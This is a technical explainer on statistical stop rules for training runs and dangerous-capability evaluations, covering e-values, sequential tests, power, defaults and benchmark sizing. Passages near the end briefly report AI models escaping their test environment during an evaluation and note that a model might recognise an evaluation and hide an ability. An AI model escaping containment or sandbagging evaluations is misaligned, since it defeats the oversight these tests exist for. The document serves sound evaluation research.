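Group-sequential boundaries lose their guarantee if engineers add a sixth batch because the fifth was inconclusive. Tests based on e-values remain valid when engineers do this. In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2020) define an e-value as a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test (here, that the model is healthy) is true. They compare it to a gamble in which a ticket costs $1 and pays out the e-value in dollars. If the model is healthy, buying tickets is not expected to make money, so a payout of $20 is a reason to doubt that the model is healthy.

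If the gamble's average payout is at most $1, a payout of $20 or more can happen at most 5% of the time, which limits the error rate. Engineers who see a payout of $3 can bet it all on another batch of new questions, and the payouts multiply. The 5% limit still holds, because no strategy for deciding whether to continue can make these fair bets profitable. Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-value because its expected multiplier under the 80% hypothesis is 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.

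A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. An ordinary interval has its stated coverage only at one planned sample size. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence keeps its coverage at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the interval is valid whenever the evaluator stops. A floor rule could then be to stop the run if the whole interval is ever below 80%.

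*CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals for a language model's score on a fixed pool of questions. The intervals account only for the randomness in which of those questions the evaluator has asked so far. This suits the narrow reading of a benchmark, but on the broad reading a developer still has to allow for question noise.

A test that allows stopping at any time requires stronger evidence. In one example, Grünwald and colleagues show that a well-chosen e-value may require a result up to 2.72 standard errors from the expected value, compared with 1.96 for a conventional test at one fixed sample size. Stopping early saves part of the extra data this requires. In their experiments with another common test, the e-value version needed about as much data as the conventional one.

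*AdapBench* (Koch, Heisterberg and colleagues, 2026) stops a software speed test early if an e-value method detects a change or rules one out, or if the test seems unlikely to reach a decision within its budget. If the full budget runs out, it switches to a conventional interval to recover the lost power, and the design allows for the error rates of both methods. On eight Java projects, it cut running time by 42% at matched accuracy.

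### A new checkpoint needs a new hypothesis

Wald's test, group-sequential boundaries and e-values all let engineers add benchmark questions while testing one fixed model. A later checkpoint is a different model, so engineers usually start a new test at each checkpoint and divide the 5% error rate among the tests. With 20 checkpoints, Bonferroni's correction raises the upper boundary of each one-sided test from 20 to 400.

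Engineers can also change the hypothesis to "the model has been at 80% or better at every checkpoint so far". If each look uses new questions, they can multiply the likelihood ratios from all the checkpoints, and F stays below 5% for a run of any length. However, this test becomes very slow after a long healthy period. After ten healthy looks of 200 questions, the ratio is typically a few billionths. If accuracy then falls to 74%, the ratio takes about 11 more looks to reach 20.

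The CUSUM chart solves this by resetting to zero, which is equivalent to never letting the ratio drop below 1. Good scores from early in training therefore can't mask a later decline. However, the chart doesn't keep F below a fixed limit. Any healthy run will trigger a false alarm if it continues long enough, so the developer controls the average time to a false alarm instead.

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) similarly treats the validity of repeated tests and the detection of change as separate problems for models in use. She notes that after a detector finds a change, earlier guarantees may have to be rebuilt for the changed system.

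When every checkpoint is tested on the same benchmark questions, multiplying betting scores across checkpoints is not valid for conclusions about questions beyond the benchmark. The checkpoint results share the noise from the choice of questions, so the bets are no longer fair.

### Adaptive evaluation in 2026

Recent work uses these methods to save money on evaluations, and some of it can be used in a stop rule. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's approach to existing results from 206 models that interpret images and text. The benchmark combined six datasets with about 14,400 examples, and the method added 100 examples at a time. Evaluation could end when, for example, the interval was narrow enough, two models clearly differed, or a score was confidently above or below a threshold.

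The threshold option most resembles a floor rule. In a simulated model-development project, Arviv and colleagues discarded models that scored below 60 points and measured the others to within two points. This took 30% of the full sample budget, compared with 50% without the threshold, and removed 86 models early. Measuring each model only to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the examples. A developer who runs hundreds of looks could save many examples this way, because most healthy checkpoints will be well above the floor.

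The guarantee assumes that examples are independent, scores are close to normally distributed and the number of checks is fixed in advance. It applies to each model separately. Arviv and colleagues left out the correction for comparing many models, so a developer who applies the method to 20 checkpoints would have to add one.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool released by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The tool uses a Bayesian model to track an interval, 97% by default, for each question and each group of questions. It stops asking when the interval is narrower than a chosen width or when more answers barely narrow it. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing doesn't end before a rare success can appear. This is a sensible precaution for a ceiling rule on a dangerous ability.

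Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and the target was an interval five points wide. The tool saved 57% to 97% of the attempts overall, and 59% to 84% for right-or-wrong scores. The shortened evaluations differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, savings may be smaller in evaluations that plan fewer attempts, and questions must come in random order. AISI suggests first running the tool in "shadow mode", which completes the evaluation and reports what the tool would have saved.

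As a stop rule, optstop is weak because it controls the width of the interval, not the error rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A five-point interval around 78% also leaves it unclear whether the model's true score is above 77%. Developers could use optstop to spend fewer resources on routine looks, but they would still need one of the other tests to decide whether to stop the run.

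### Setting the threshold from past runs

Every calculation so far relies on assumptions about noise, most of which a developer with enough past runs can avoid. For a floor rule, the developer takes the runs that turned out well, finds the lowest score in each, and sets the threshold so that it would have stopped at most 5% of those runs. Using the lowest score accounts for repeated looks, since a single score below the threshold is enough to stop a run. If all the runs used the same benchmark, the threshold also adjusts for questions that happen to be too hard.

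Suppose n healthy past runs and a healthy new one are all comparable, so that each is equally likely to contain the lowest score. If the threshold is just below the lowest score in the past runs, the new run falls below it with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a false-stop rate of 5% or less therefore takes at least 19 past runs. With five, the developer can only guarantee a rate of about 17% or less.

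*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to stop coding agents that were likely to fail, a problem that differs from stopping a training run but has the same structure. A small model scored the risk of failure from an agent's latest steps, first at step 5 and then at every third step. For agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, Liang and colleagues took the highest score from each of 90 successful runs and set the threshold so that it would have stopped at most four of them.

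The results on new tasks were far from the 5% target. The threshold stopped 1.0% of the runs that would have succeeded on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% of those on a part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. The monitor distinguished failures from successes about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs explain part of the difference, and that the scores of successful runs may also have shifted. The median successful run had 16 steps on Pro, enough for four checks, and 13 on Verified, enough for three.

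A monitor's calibrated threshold can also differ greatly between tasks. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a chart that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. The threshold that gave about 5% false alarms on healthy examples was 11.4 on one mathematics benchmark and 47.7 on another. The first threshold would probably have caused many more false alarms on the second benchmark.

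Few laboratories have 19 comparable training runs of a large model, because each run is expensive and developers usually change the data, model size or training method between runs. Small runs are affordable, but their scores can be much noisier than those of large runs, as they were for OLMo 2 on GSM8K. A threshold based on small runs would therefore probably be too loose.

The method is more realistic for routine fine-tuning, where a company may train dozens of similar models a month with the same recipe and benchmark. Even there, the developer must keep the number of looks the same and make sure the past runs were healthy. If someone overlooked a decline in one of them, its low scores would lower the threshold and make the same decline harder to catch next time.

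## Missed stops, power and the burden of proof

Lowering the threshold to 71.5% makes false stops rare, but a model whose true accuracy has fallen to 74% will then pass most looks. A rule's power is the chance that it stops the run when a change of a stated size has occurred, and the chance of a missed stop is one minus the power.

A rule's power depends on the size of the decline, because large declines are easier to catch than small ones. With 200 questions, the original 77% rule has 81% power to detect a fall to 74%, but only 59% power to detect a fall to 76%. Medical researchers usually want at least 80% power to detect the smallest difference that would matter to patients. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a study underpowered if it is too small to reach that level, and warns against calculating power from the observed result after the trial,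 a calculation that adds no information. A developer should likewise choose the decline it wants to catch before seeing any scores.

### The chance of firing at each true accuracy

A table showing the chance that a rule fires at each true accuracy fully describes how the rule behaves at a single look. The rule here fires when measured accuracy is below 77%.

| True accuracy | 50 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
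|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 18% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 80% | 29% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 78% | 42% | 33% | 21% |
| 77% | 49% | 46% | 48% |
| 76% | 55% | 59% | 76% |
| 74% | 68% | 81% | 98% |
| 72% | 78% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Above the 77% threshold, the figures are the chances of a false stop, and below it they are the rule's power. Under a perfect rule, the chance of stopping would jump from 0% to 100% at the threshold. Adding questions brings the real curve closer to that jump.

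However, adding questions barely changes the middle row. If true accuracy is exactly 77%, scores spread out around 77%, and about half of them fall below it. A larger benchmark narrows the spread, but the threshold is still in the middle. (The figures are slightly under 50% because of the lopsided binomial and, with 200 and 1,000 questions, because a score of exactly 77% doesn't fire the rule.)

A developer who can't accept a true accuracy of 77% therefore shouldn't set the threshold at 77%. On 200 questions, a rule that stops training at 159 or fewer correct answers (79.5%) would stop a model with a true accuracy of 77% about 82% of the time, but it would also stop a healthy model at 80% in 46% of evaluations. The threshold has to lie between the accuracy at which the developer wants training to continue and the accuracy at which it wants training to stop, and 200 questions are too few to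 distinguish 80% from 77% reliably.

### Several chances to catch a lasting decline

If a model falls to 74% and stays there, the rule can detect the decline at any later look, whereas a dip that lasts for one checkpoint can be detected only at that checkpoint. With new questions each time, the original rule detects a lasting decline within two looks 96% of the time and within three looks 99% of the time. If every look uses the same questions and half the variance is shared, those figures are 92% and 95%. In that case, about 2% of declines would still be undetected after five looks, mostly because the fixed questions happened to be easy.

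Repeated looks make a strict threshold more tolerable, but the run keeps training a damaged model until one of them triggers the rule. Suppose engineers run one look a day with new questions, and the model declines at a random moment between looks. The original rule stops the run about 18 hours later on average, while the 71.5% rule takes nearly four days.

The delay also determines whether the team can recover. If the software saves a checkpoint at each look and keeps only the latest three, the 71.5% rule has about a 59% chance of firing after the last healthy checkpoint has been deleted, compared with about 4% for the original rule. Keeping more checkpoints may be cheaper than accepting more false stops.

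### Delay when a dangerous ability is rising

Under a ceiling rule, the ability may keep growing without triggering the rule. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this delay in detection. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and set the threshold at 5. Each test can detect a certain level of danger, and a model fails every test above its own level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

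If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, and the model has reached level y, the chance that nobody has noticed it crossing the threshold is

chance of a missed crossing = e^(−k(y − 5))

Bova and colleagues compared two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other (k = 2 and k = 0.5). Danger rose by one unit per time step. The better tests detected the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. The weaker tests had just under a 10% chance of missing it completely, and when they did detect it, they took 1.5 steps on average.

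The chance of missing the crossing was much higher when the tests detected little at high levels. With the detection rate reduced to 0.1 above level 6, it was about 10% for the better tests and 40% for the weaker ones. When the threshold was also moved into this poorly tested range, it exceeded 80% for both. Bova and colleagues chose these detection rates for illustration, so the rates don't describe any real set of evaluations. But their model includes a cause of missed stops that the binomial formula leaves out, which is that a benchmark may have plenty of questions but none hard enough to show that an AI model has passed the threshold.

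The schedule can also cause a missed stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluations can't run constantly, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how a dangerous ability could emerge before the next scheduled test. A developer can allow for this by lowering the ceiling. If the pass rate must not exceed 50% and could rise by five points between evaluations, the rule should aim to catch a model at 45%.

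### Two defaults

When a score is too close to the threshold to show whether the model has crossed it, the rule must still specify whether to stop or continue. One option is to continue by default and stop only if the data show that the model has crossed the threshold.

1. Halting a run has a large and certain cost.
2. If the model has not crossed the line, halting it gains nothing.
3. Sampling error often puts a score on the wrong side of the line.
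4. The run should therefore stop only when its score would be unlikely for a model on the acceptable side.

The other option is to stop by default, which means stopping unless the data show that the model has not crossed the line.

1. If the model has crossed the line, further training may cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. An unclear score is compatible with a model that has crossed it.
3. The developer can often reduce the doubt by running more tests, which the people at risk usually can't do.
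4. The run should therefore continue only when its score would be unlikely for a model that has crossed the line.

The two defaults can lead to opposite decisions on the same score. Suppose a ceiling rule sets a limit of 50% on a test of 45 independent questions, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error. A model whose true pass rate is exactly 50% has a 3.6% chance of getting 16 or fewer correct and a 6.8% chance of getting 17 or fewer. A score of 16 or fewer (36%) would therefore show that the model is below the limit, and by symmetry a score of 29 or more (64%) would show that it is above. A score from 17 to 28 shows neither, so the decision depends on the default. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 21 out of 45 on software tasks would be in this range.

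| True pass rate | Chance of a stop if the run continues by default | Chance of a stop if the run stops by default |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Under 0.01% | 16% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 96% |
| 60% | 33% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | Nearly 100% |

Both rules use a 5% error rate, but the rule that continues by default applies it to unnecessary stops, while the rule that stops by default applies it to missed stops. The first rule fails to stop two-thirds of models at 60%, and the second stops two-thirds of models at 40%.

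The same problem arises in the running example. A model must get at least 165 of 200 questions right to show at the 5% level that its true accuracy is above 77%. A healthy model with a true accuracy of 80% does so only 22% of the time, so a rule that stops by default would halt it at nearly four in five looks.

Some evaluators add a third verdict. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision-support systems before deployment, labels a result "inconclusive" when the confidence interval includes the threshold. This describes the evidence more accurately, but a stop rule still needs a default, because the training run must either continue or wait while engineers collect more data.

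### The case for each default

The best argument for continuing by default is that people stop obeying a rule that halts too many acceptable runs. Under the opposite default, a model with a true pass rate of 40%, ten points below the limit, would trigger a stop at two looks out of three. Bova and colleagues say that people often dismiss early warnings as false positives when a deadline is tight, and list this among the barriers to effective testing. If most warnings are false, dismissing them will look reasonable, and people may keep doing so when a warning is real.

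Supporters of stopping by default can reply that a stop need not be very disruptive, since the rule could pause the run for a day while engineers test the model on several hundred more questions. They can also argue that continuing by default gives developers a reason to measure poorly. On a four-question test, a model at the 50% limit gets everything right 6.25% of the time, so even a perfect score can't show at the 5% level that a model is above the limit. A developer who wanted to avoid stops could use a benchmark that small. If the run stops by default, such a benchmark can never clear the model, so the developer has a reason to use a better one.

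The best argument for stopping by default is that some missed dangers can't be undone, and the harm may come before release. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. A check of the finished model just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

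People who favour continuing by default can answer that the break-in happened during an evaluation, so a default that requires more testing of dangerous abilities also carries some risk unless the developer improves containment too. They can add that a careful developer that keeps stopping may lose its lead to a less careful one.

For a floor rule, the argument for continuing by default seems stronger, provided the team keeps old checkpoints, because the team can then usually undo the damage. For a ceiling rule on a severe danger, the argument for stopping by default is more persuasive, and such a rule rarely halts a run while the model is still weak. A model with a true pass rate of 20% would clear the 45-question test more than 99% of the time. UK AISI similarly says that arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous are good for systems of low ability, but that confidence in them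 should fall as test results approach the threshold.

Many published evaluations leave the default unstated. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that companies usually don't explain why strong results on dangerous abilities still indicate safety. It gives the example of OpenAI, which didn't say what results on its biological evaluations would change its mind.

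### Costs and prior probabilities

Neither default justifies an error rate of 5%. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises the 5% convention in medicine. Researchers fix the chance of a false positive at 5% and let the sample size determine the chance of a miss, without giving a reason to tolerate many more misses than false positives. They use the same 5% whether the difference in patients' welfare is large or small.

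A developer can instead derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for the decision to release a model, and the same reasoning works for a stop rule. Let L be the cost of a missed stop divided by the cost of a false one. The prior odds are the probability that the model has crossed the line, judged before the look, divided by the probability that it hasn't. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

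likelihood ratio × prior odds × L > 1

The running example uses the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, which compares a damaged model at 74% accuracy with a healthy one at 80%. On 200 questions, this ratio is closest to 1 at 154 correct answers. The table shows the highest number of correct answers at which the run should stop.

| Cost of a missed stop relative to a false one | 1% prior chance of damage | 10% prior chance | 50% prior chance |
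|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 140 (70.0%) | 147 (73.5%) | 154 (77.0%) |
| 10 times | 147 (73.5%) | 154 (77.0%) | 160 (80.0%) |
| 100 times | 154 (77.0%) | 161 (80.5%) | 167 (83.5%) |

Multiplying either L or the prior odds by ten moves the threshold by six or seven answers. If damage has a 10% prior chance and a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a false one, the threshold should be 80.5%. The rule would then stop a healthy model at about 60% of looks. This policy has the lowest expected loss with this benchmark, but a developer in that position should probably use a larger benchmark.

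Choosing the inputs is the hard part. People who want the run to continue may find reasons to think that damage is unlikely, so before training the developer should write down the rule, the prior probability of damage, and the harm it assigns to each kind of error. The harm from a missed stop also depends on the type of rule. Under a floor rule, the next look will soon give another chance to catch a lasting decline, so the harm is mainly the training wasted until then. Under a ceiling rule, missing the crossing at a single look could give someone enough time to steal dangerous weights. The table also considers only models at 74% or 80%, but a real model could be at 77% or 70%.

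### When the model has never succeeded

For some dangerous behaviours, even a success rate of one in a thousand is too high, and a test will usually find no successes at all. A zero still gives an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 30 failures the exact limit is 9.5%. The Clopper-Pearson limit for the same result is higher, at 11.6%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side. After 520 failures the exact limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

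Kaur uses 520 because that is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful response to 1% of such prompts has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, and at a rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts at a rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

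A likelihood ratio shows how far a clean record should change someone's mind. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate of 0.1% with an acceptable rate of half that. For 520 clean prompts,

likelihood ratio = (0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the clean record lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to about 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability drops to about 7%. A clean record on AdvBench is therefore good evidence about fairly common harms and almost none about rare ones. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio has to fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

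A single harmful response can be stronger evidence than a clean record. With the rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful response in 520 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which raises the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 61%. With the rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result supports the lower rate, because we would expect about five harmful responses at the higher one. These calculations only compare two rates. Kaur considers whether the model can produce a dangerous output at all, and argues that one reproduced example is strong evidence that it can, while a clean record provides almost no evidence either way.

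### Testing for the absence of an ability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, treats the absence of a capability as a claim that needs its own test. An evaluator sets a safety threshold p₀ for the success rate, runs n independent trials and counts k successes. In a standard one-sided test, the evaluator concludes that the true rate is below p₀ only if a model with a true rate of p₀ would have at most a 5% chance of k or fewer successes. With p₀ at 50% and 45 trials, the test requires 16 or fewer successes. When there are no successes, it gives the rule of three.

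Their sequential version, based on Wald's test, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is truly absent. This helps with a moderate threshold, but it wouldn't solve the problem of rare behaviours. Even if the full 40% reduction applied to the 29,956 prompts in Kaur's calculation, about 18,000 would remain.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous ability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract doesn't name these evaluations, so it isn't grounds for dismissing any particular company's result.

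For evaluations of several abilities, they derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections (Simes is less strict). A stop rule may not need either one. If a run can continue only when every ability passes its own test at the 5% level, a model with one dangerous ability has at most a 5% chance of continuing, because that ability must pass too. However, requiring every ability to pass causes more false stops. A model with a true pass rate of 30% on each of eight independent 45-question tests would pass all eight only 24% of the time.

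All these calculations require a count of independent trials, which published results often don't give in usable form. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by several developers. OpenAI's result covered repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. The choice of unit can change the upper limit on the success rate. If a model has zero successes on ten tasks with 30 attempts each, the limit is 1% if all 300 attempts are independent trials, but 26% if only the ten tasks are.

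The limits also apply only to the testing method the evaluators used. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show that an ability is present but can't set an upper bound on it, because a better method may succeed where the first one failed. On one test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded 5% of the time. With different supporting software, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. No confidence interval around the 5% would have included those results. This is one reason *Safety Cases* (2024) requires developers to show a large margin of safety when they argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The gap between 16 correct answers and the 50% limit covers only sampling error, so the safety margin has to be added to that gap.

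Better methods of drawing out an ability can also make a failed attempt more informative. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign by skilled testers that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean responses at the 0.1% harm rate. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would give a ratio of only 0.67. The whole campaign counts as one trial because the testers base each prompt on the previous responses.

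To estimate the 90%, evaluators have to run the campaign on a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides an ability that the reference model shows.

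## Choosing the benchmark size before the run

A developer can work back from the errors it will tolerate to the benchmark it needs, in six steps.

1. Choose p0, the lowest true accuracy at which the run should continue undisturbed, and p1, the accuracy that the rule must catch.
2. Fix the number of looks K, the run-wide false-stop rate F and the power wanted at a single look.
3. Derive the per-look false-stop probability a from F and K.
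4. Solve for the number of questions n and the threshold t together.
5. Check the answer with the exact binomial sum, or by simulation.
6. Write the rule down before training starts.

The first step has the largest effect on cost, because halving the gap between p0 and p1 roughly quadruples the number of questions.

### Solving for the size and the threshold

Let z_a be the number of standard errors below its mean that a score falls with probability a, and z_b the same for the allowed chance of a miss. A healthy model should score below the threshold with probability a, so

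t = p0 − z_a × √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

A damaged model should score above it only as often as the allowed chance of a miss, so

t = p1 + z_b × √(p1(1 − p1)/n)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = [(z_a √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_b √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]²

In the running example, p0 is 80%. Suppose the developer wants F = 5% over 20 independent looks and 90% power at a single look. The Šidák correction gives a = 0.256%, so z_a is 2.80 and z_b is 1.28. To detect a fall to 77%, the numerator is 2.80 × 0.400 + 1.28 × 0.421, or 1.66. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives about 3,060 questions, and the threshold from the first equation is 78.0%. With one look and a 5% error rate, z_a drops to 1.64 and about 1,590 questions are enough.

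| True accuracy to catch | Questions, one look | Threshold | Questions, 20 looks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 3,530 | 78.9% | 6,810 | 78.6% |
| 77% | 1,590 | 78.4% | 3,060 | 78.0% |
| 76% | 910 | 77.8% | 1,740 | 77.3% |
| 74% | 410 | 76.8% | 790 | 76.0% |
| 70% | 160 | 74.7% | 290 | 73.4% |

For a ceiling rule, p1 lies above p0 and the signs in the two threshold equations change. Detecting a rise from 20% to 26% takes 790 questions, the same number as detecting a fall from 80% to 74%.

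Factories have long used this formula to decide when to halt production. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes a manager whose production line makes 10% defective items. He wants to catch a rise to 20% but doesn't want to stop the line unless the process has clearly got worse. To keep the chance of a false stop at 5% and the chance of a miss at 10%, he has to inspect 102 items. A continuity correction, which adds 1/|p0 − p1|, raises that to 112.

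The fifth step is necessary because the formula relies on the normal curve. The manual for JMP, a statistics program, warns that the real error rate can differ noticeably from the stated one for small samples or for proportions near 0 or 1. The difference is visible even with 786 questions, the formula's unrounded answer for a fall to 74%. With that many questions, a rule that stops at 597 or fewer correct answers has a false-stop probability of about 0.31% per look, which is too high. Stopping at 596 or fewer lowers this to 0.24%, but power drops to 89%. With 814 questions and a stop at 618 or fewer (75.9%), the rule meets both targets. The same check raises the 3,060-question benchmark to about 3,100 questions.

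Simulation is easier than an exact calculation when questions come in groups, when the model answers each question several times, or when every look uses the same questions. Engineers give each simulated question its own chance of success, simulate many runs of 20 looks each for a healthy model, and count how often the rule stops the run. They then do the same for a damaged model. With 10,000 simulated runs, they can estimate a 5% false-stop rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

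Few developers could supply 814 new questions at each of 20 looks. If they reuse a fixed set of questions, with one answer per question, the looks share half the variance under Wang's Beta distribution, and about 730 questions would keep F within the 5% limit. This reduction is small, so it seems safer to plan for independent looks.

The written rule for this case could read, "At each of 20 scheduled checkpoints, run the 814 questions once and pause training if 618 or fewer answers are correct." It should also specify the version of the question file, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the marking script, and include the calculation behind the numbers. A developer that would accept 78% accuracy should set p0 to that value and use a larger benchmark, because this rule would pause about four in five runs at that accuracy if each checkpoint used new questions.

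### Comparisons with a baseline

A drop rule needs a different formula, because the error lies in the difference between two scores. Miller derives one for two models that answer the same questions. If δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and each model answers every question r times,

n = (z_a + z_b)² × (ω² + σ_A²/r + σ_B²/r) / δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the answer noise of the two models, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between their chances of success. This variance is zero if the difference is the same on every question.

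Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and removes all answer noise. Detecting a three-point difference in either direction, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, then takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The value 1/9 repeats an error from his pairing example. The correct value, 1/12, lowers the requirement to 727.

His second example adds back the answer noise, at 1/6 for each model, and fixes the benchmark at 198 questions. He reports that sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (His formula gives 13.3 and 7.6, or 12.9 and 6.8 with the corrected ω².) With one answer per question, the developer would need about 600 questions to get the same improvement.

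For a drop rule in the running example, z_a and z_b stay at 2.80 and 1.28. Suppose that each model's answer noise is 0.08, as under the Beta distribution, and that the question noise in the difference is a sixth of the answer noise when both are expressed as standard errors. Wang found about that ratio between two runs that started from the same checkpoint. Catching a three-point drop takes about 3,040 questions with one answer each, nearly the same number as the floor rule needs. With ten answers each, at the baseline and at every look, it takes about 380 questions, and the rule stops the run after a drop of more than 2.1 points. The number of answers per look rises from 3,040 to 3,780, but the developer has to write only an eighth as many questions.

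A developer with no data on ω² can use Wang's rule of thumb. On most of the benchmarks Wang examined, the variance of the difference between two models' single answers was close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's answer. At 80% accuracy this is 0.16, almost the same as the figure used above.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer can generate and mark 16,000 answers over the whole run, and can divide them among a few large looks or many small ones. The table assumes one answer per question, new questions at each look and a threshold that keeps F at 5%. The delay is measured from a fall at a random moment to the look that stops the run, and is given as a share of the run's planned length.

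| Looks | Questions at each | Chance of catching a fall to 74% at one look | Average delay, fall to 74% | Average delay, fall to 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,200 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 11% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 99.9% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 800 | 91% | 3% | 17% |
| 40 | 400 | 49% | 4% | 32% |
| 80 | 200 | 16% | 7% | 62% |

For the larger fall, to 74%, about 20 looks are right. With fewer, a damaged model trains for longer between evaluations, and with more, each look is too small to detect the damage. A fall to 77% is harder to detect, so it calls for five or ten larger looks. Going from 20 looks to 100 raises the benchmark size required for a fall to 74% only from 790 questions to 980. But the model has to answer the whole benchmark at every look, so the total number of answers rises from about 16,000 to 98,000.

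Within a look, the developer can ask more questions or collect more answers to each. If generating answers were the only cost, one answer per question would always give the smallest error, because a new question reduces both kinds of noise. Questions also cost money to write and check, however. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out the best balance. Let a question cost c_p and an answer c_g, so that N questions with r answers each cost N(c_p + r × c_g). For a fixed budget, the variance of the score is then proportional to

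(question noise + answer noise/r) × (c_p + r × c_g)

and it is smallest at

r = √((answer noise × c_p) / (question noise × c_g))

If the two kinds of noise are equal and a question costs as much as 100 answers, the best r (the number of answers per question) is 10 for a single look. A fixed benchmark reuses its questions but needs new answers at every look. Over 20 looks, each question therefore costs only as much as 5 answers per look, and the best r is about 2.

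Zhou and colleagues also measured how much repetition helps on real problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompts and five attempts per prompt. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems, which left little answer noise to remove. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the one that varied most. If question and answer noise were equal, the interval would narrow by 29%. The low sampling temperature of 0.3, which reduces answer noise, probably explains part of the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that repetition will help as much on their own benchmark as it did on someone else's.

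Sampling the same number of answers to every question is wasteful if the model always gets some questions right. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for a theory of capability behind AI evaluations, proposes asking every question a few times, then dividing the remaining answers in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's results. A question with a 50% chance of success would get five answers for every three given to a question with a 90% chance.

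If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, its two trial answers in the first step agree 68% of the time, and the method then gives that question no more answers. Averaging the answers from both steps would raise an 80% model's score by as much as 1.6 points under the Beta distribution, which is half the gap in the running example. Using the first answers only to set the proportions, and giving every question at least one new answer, avoids this.

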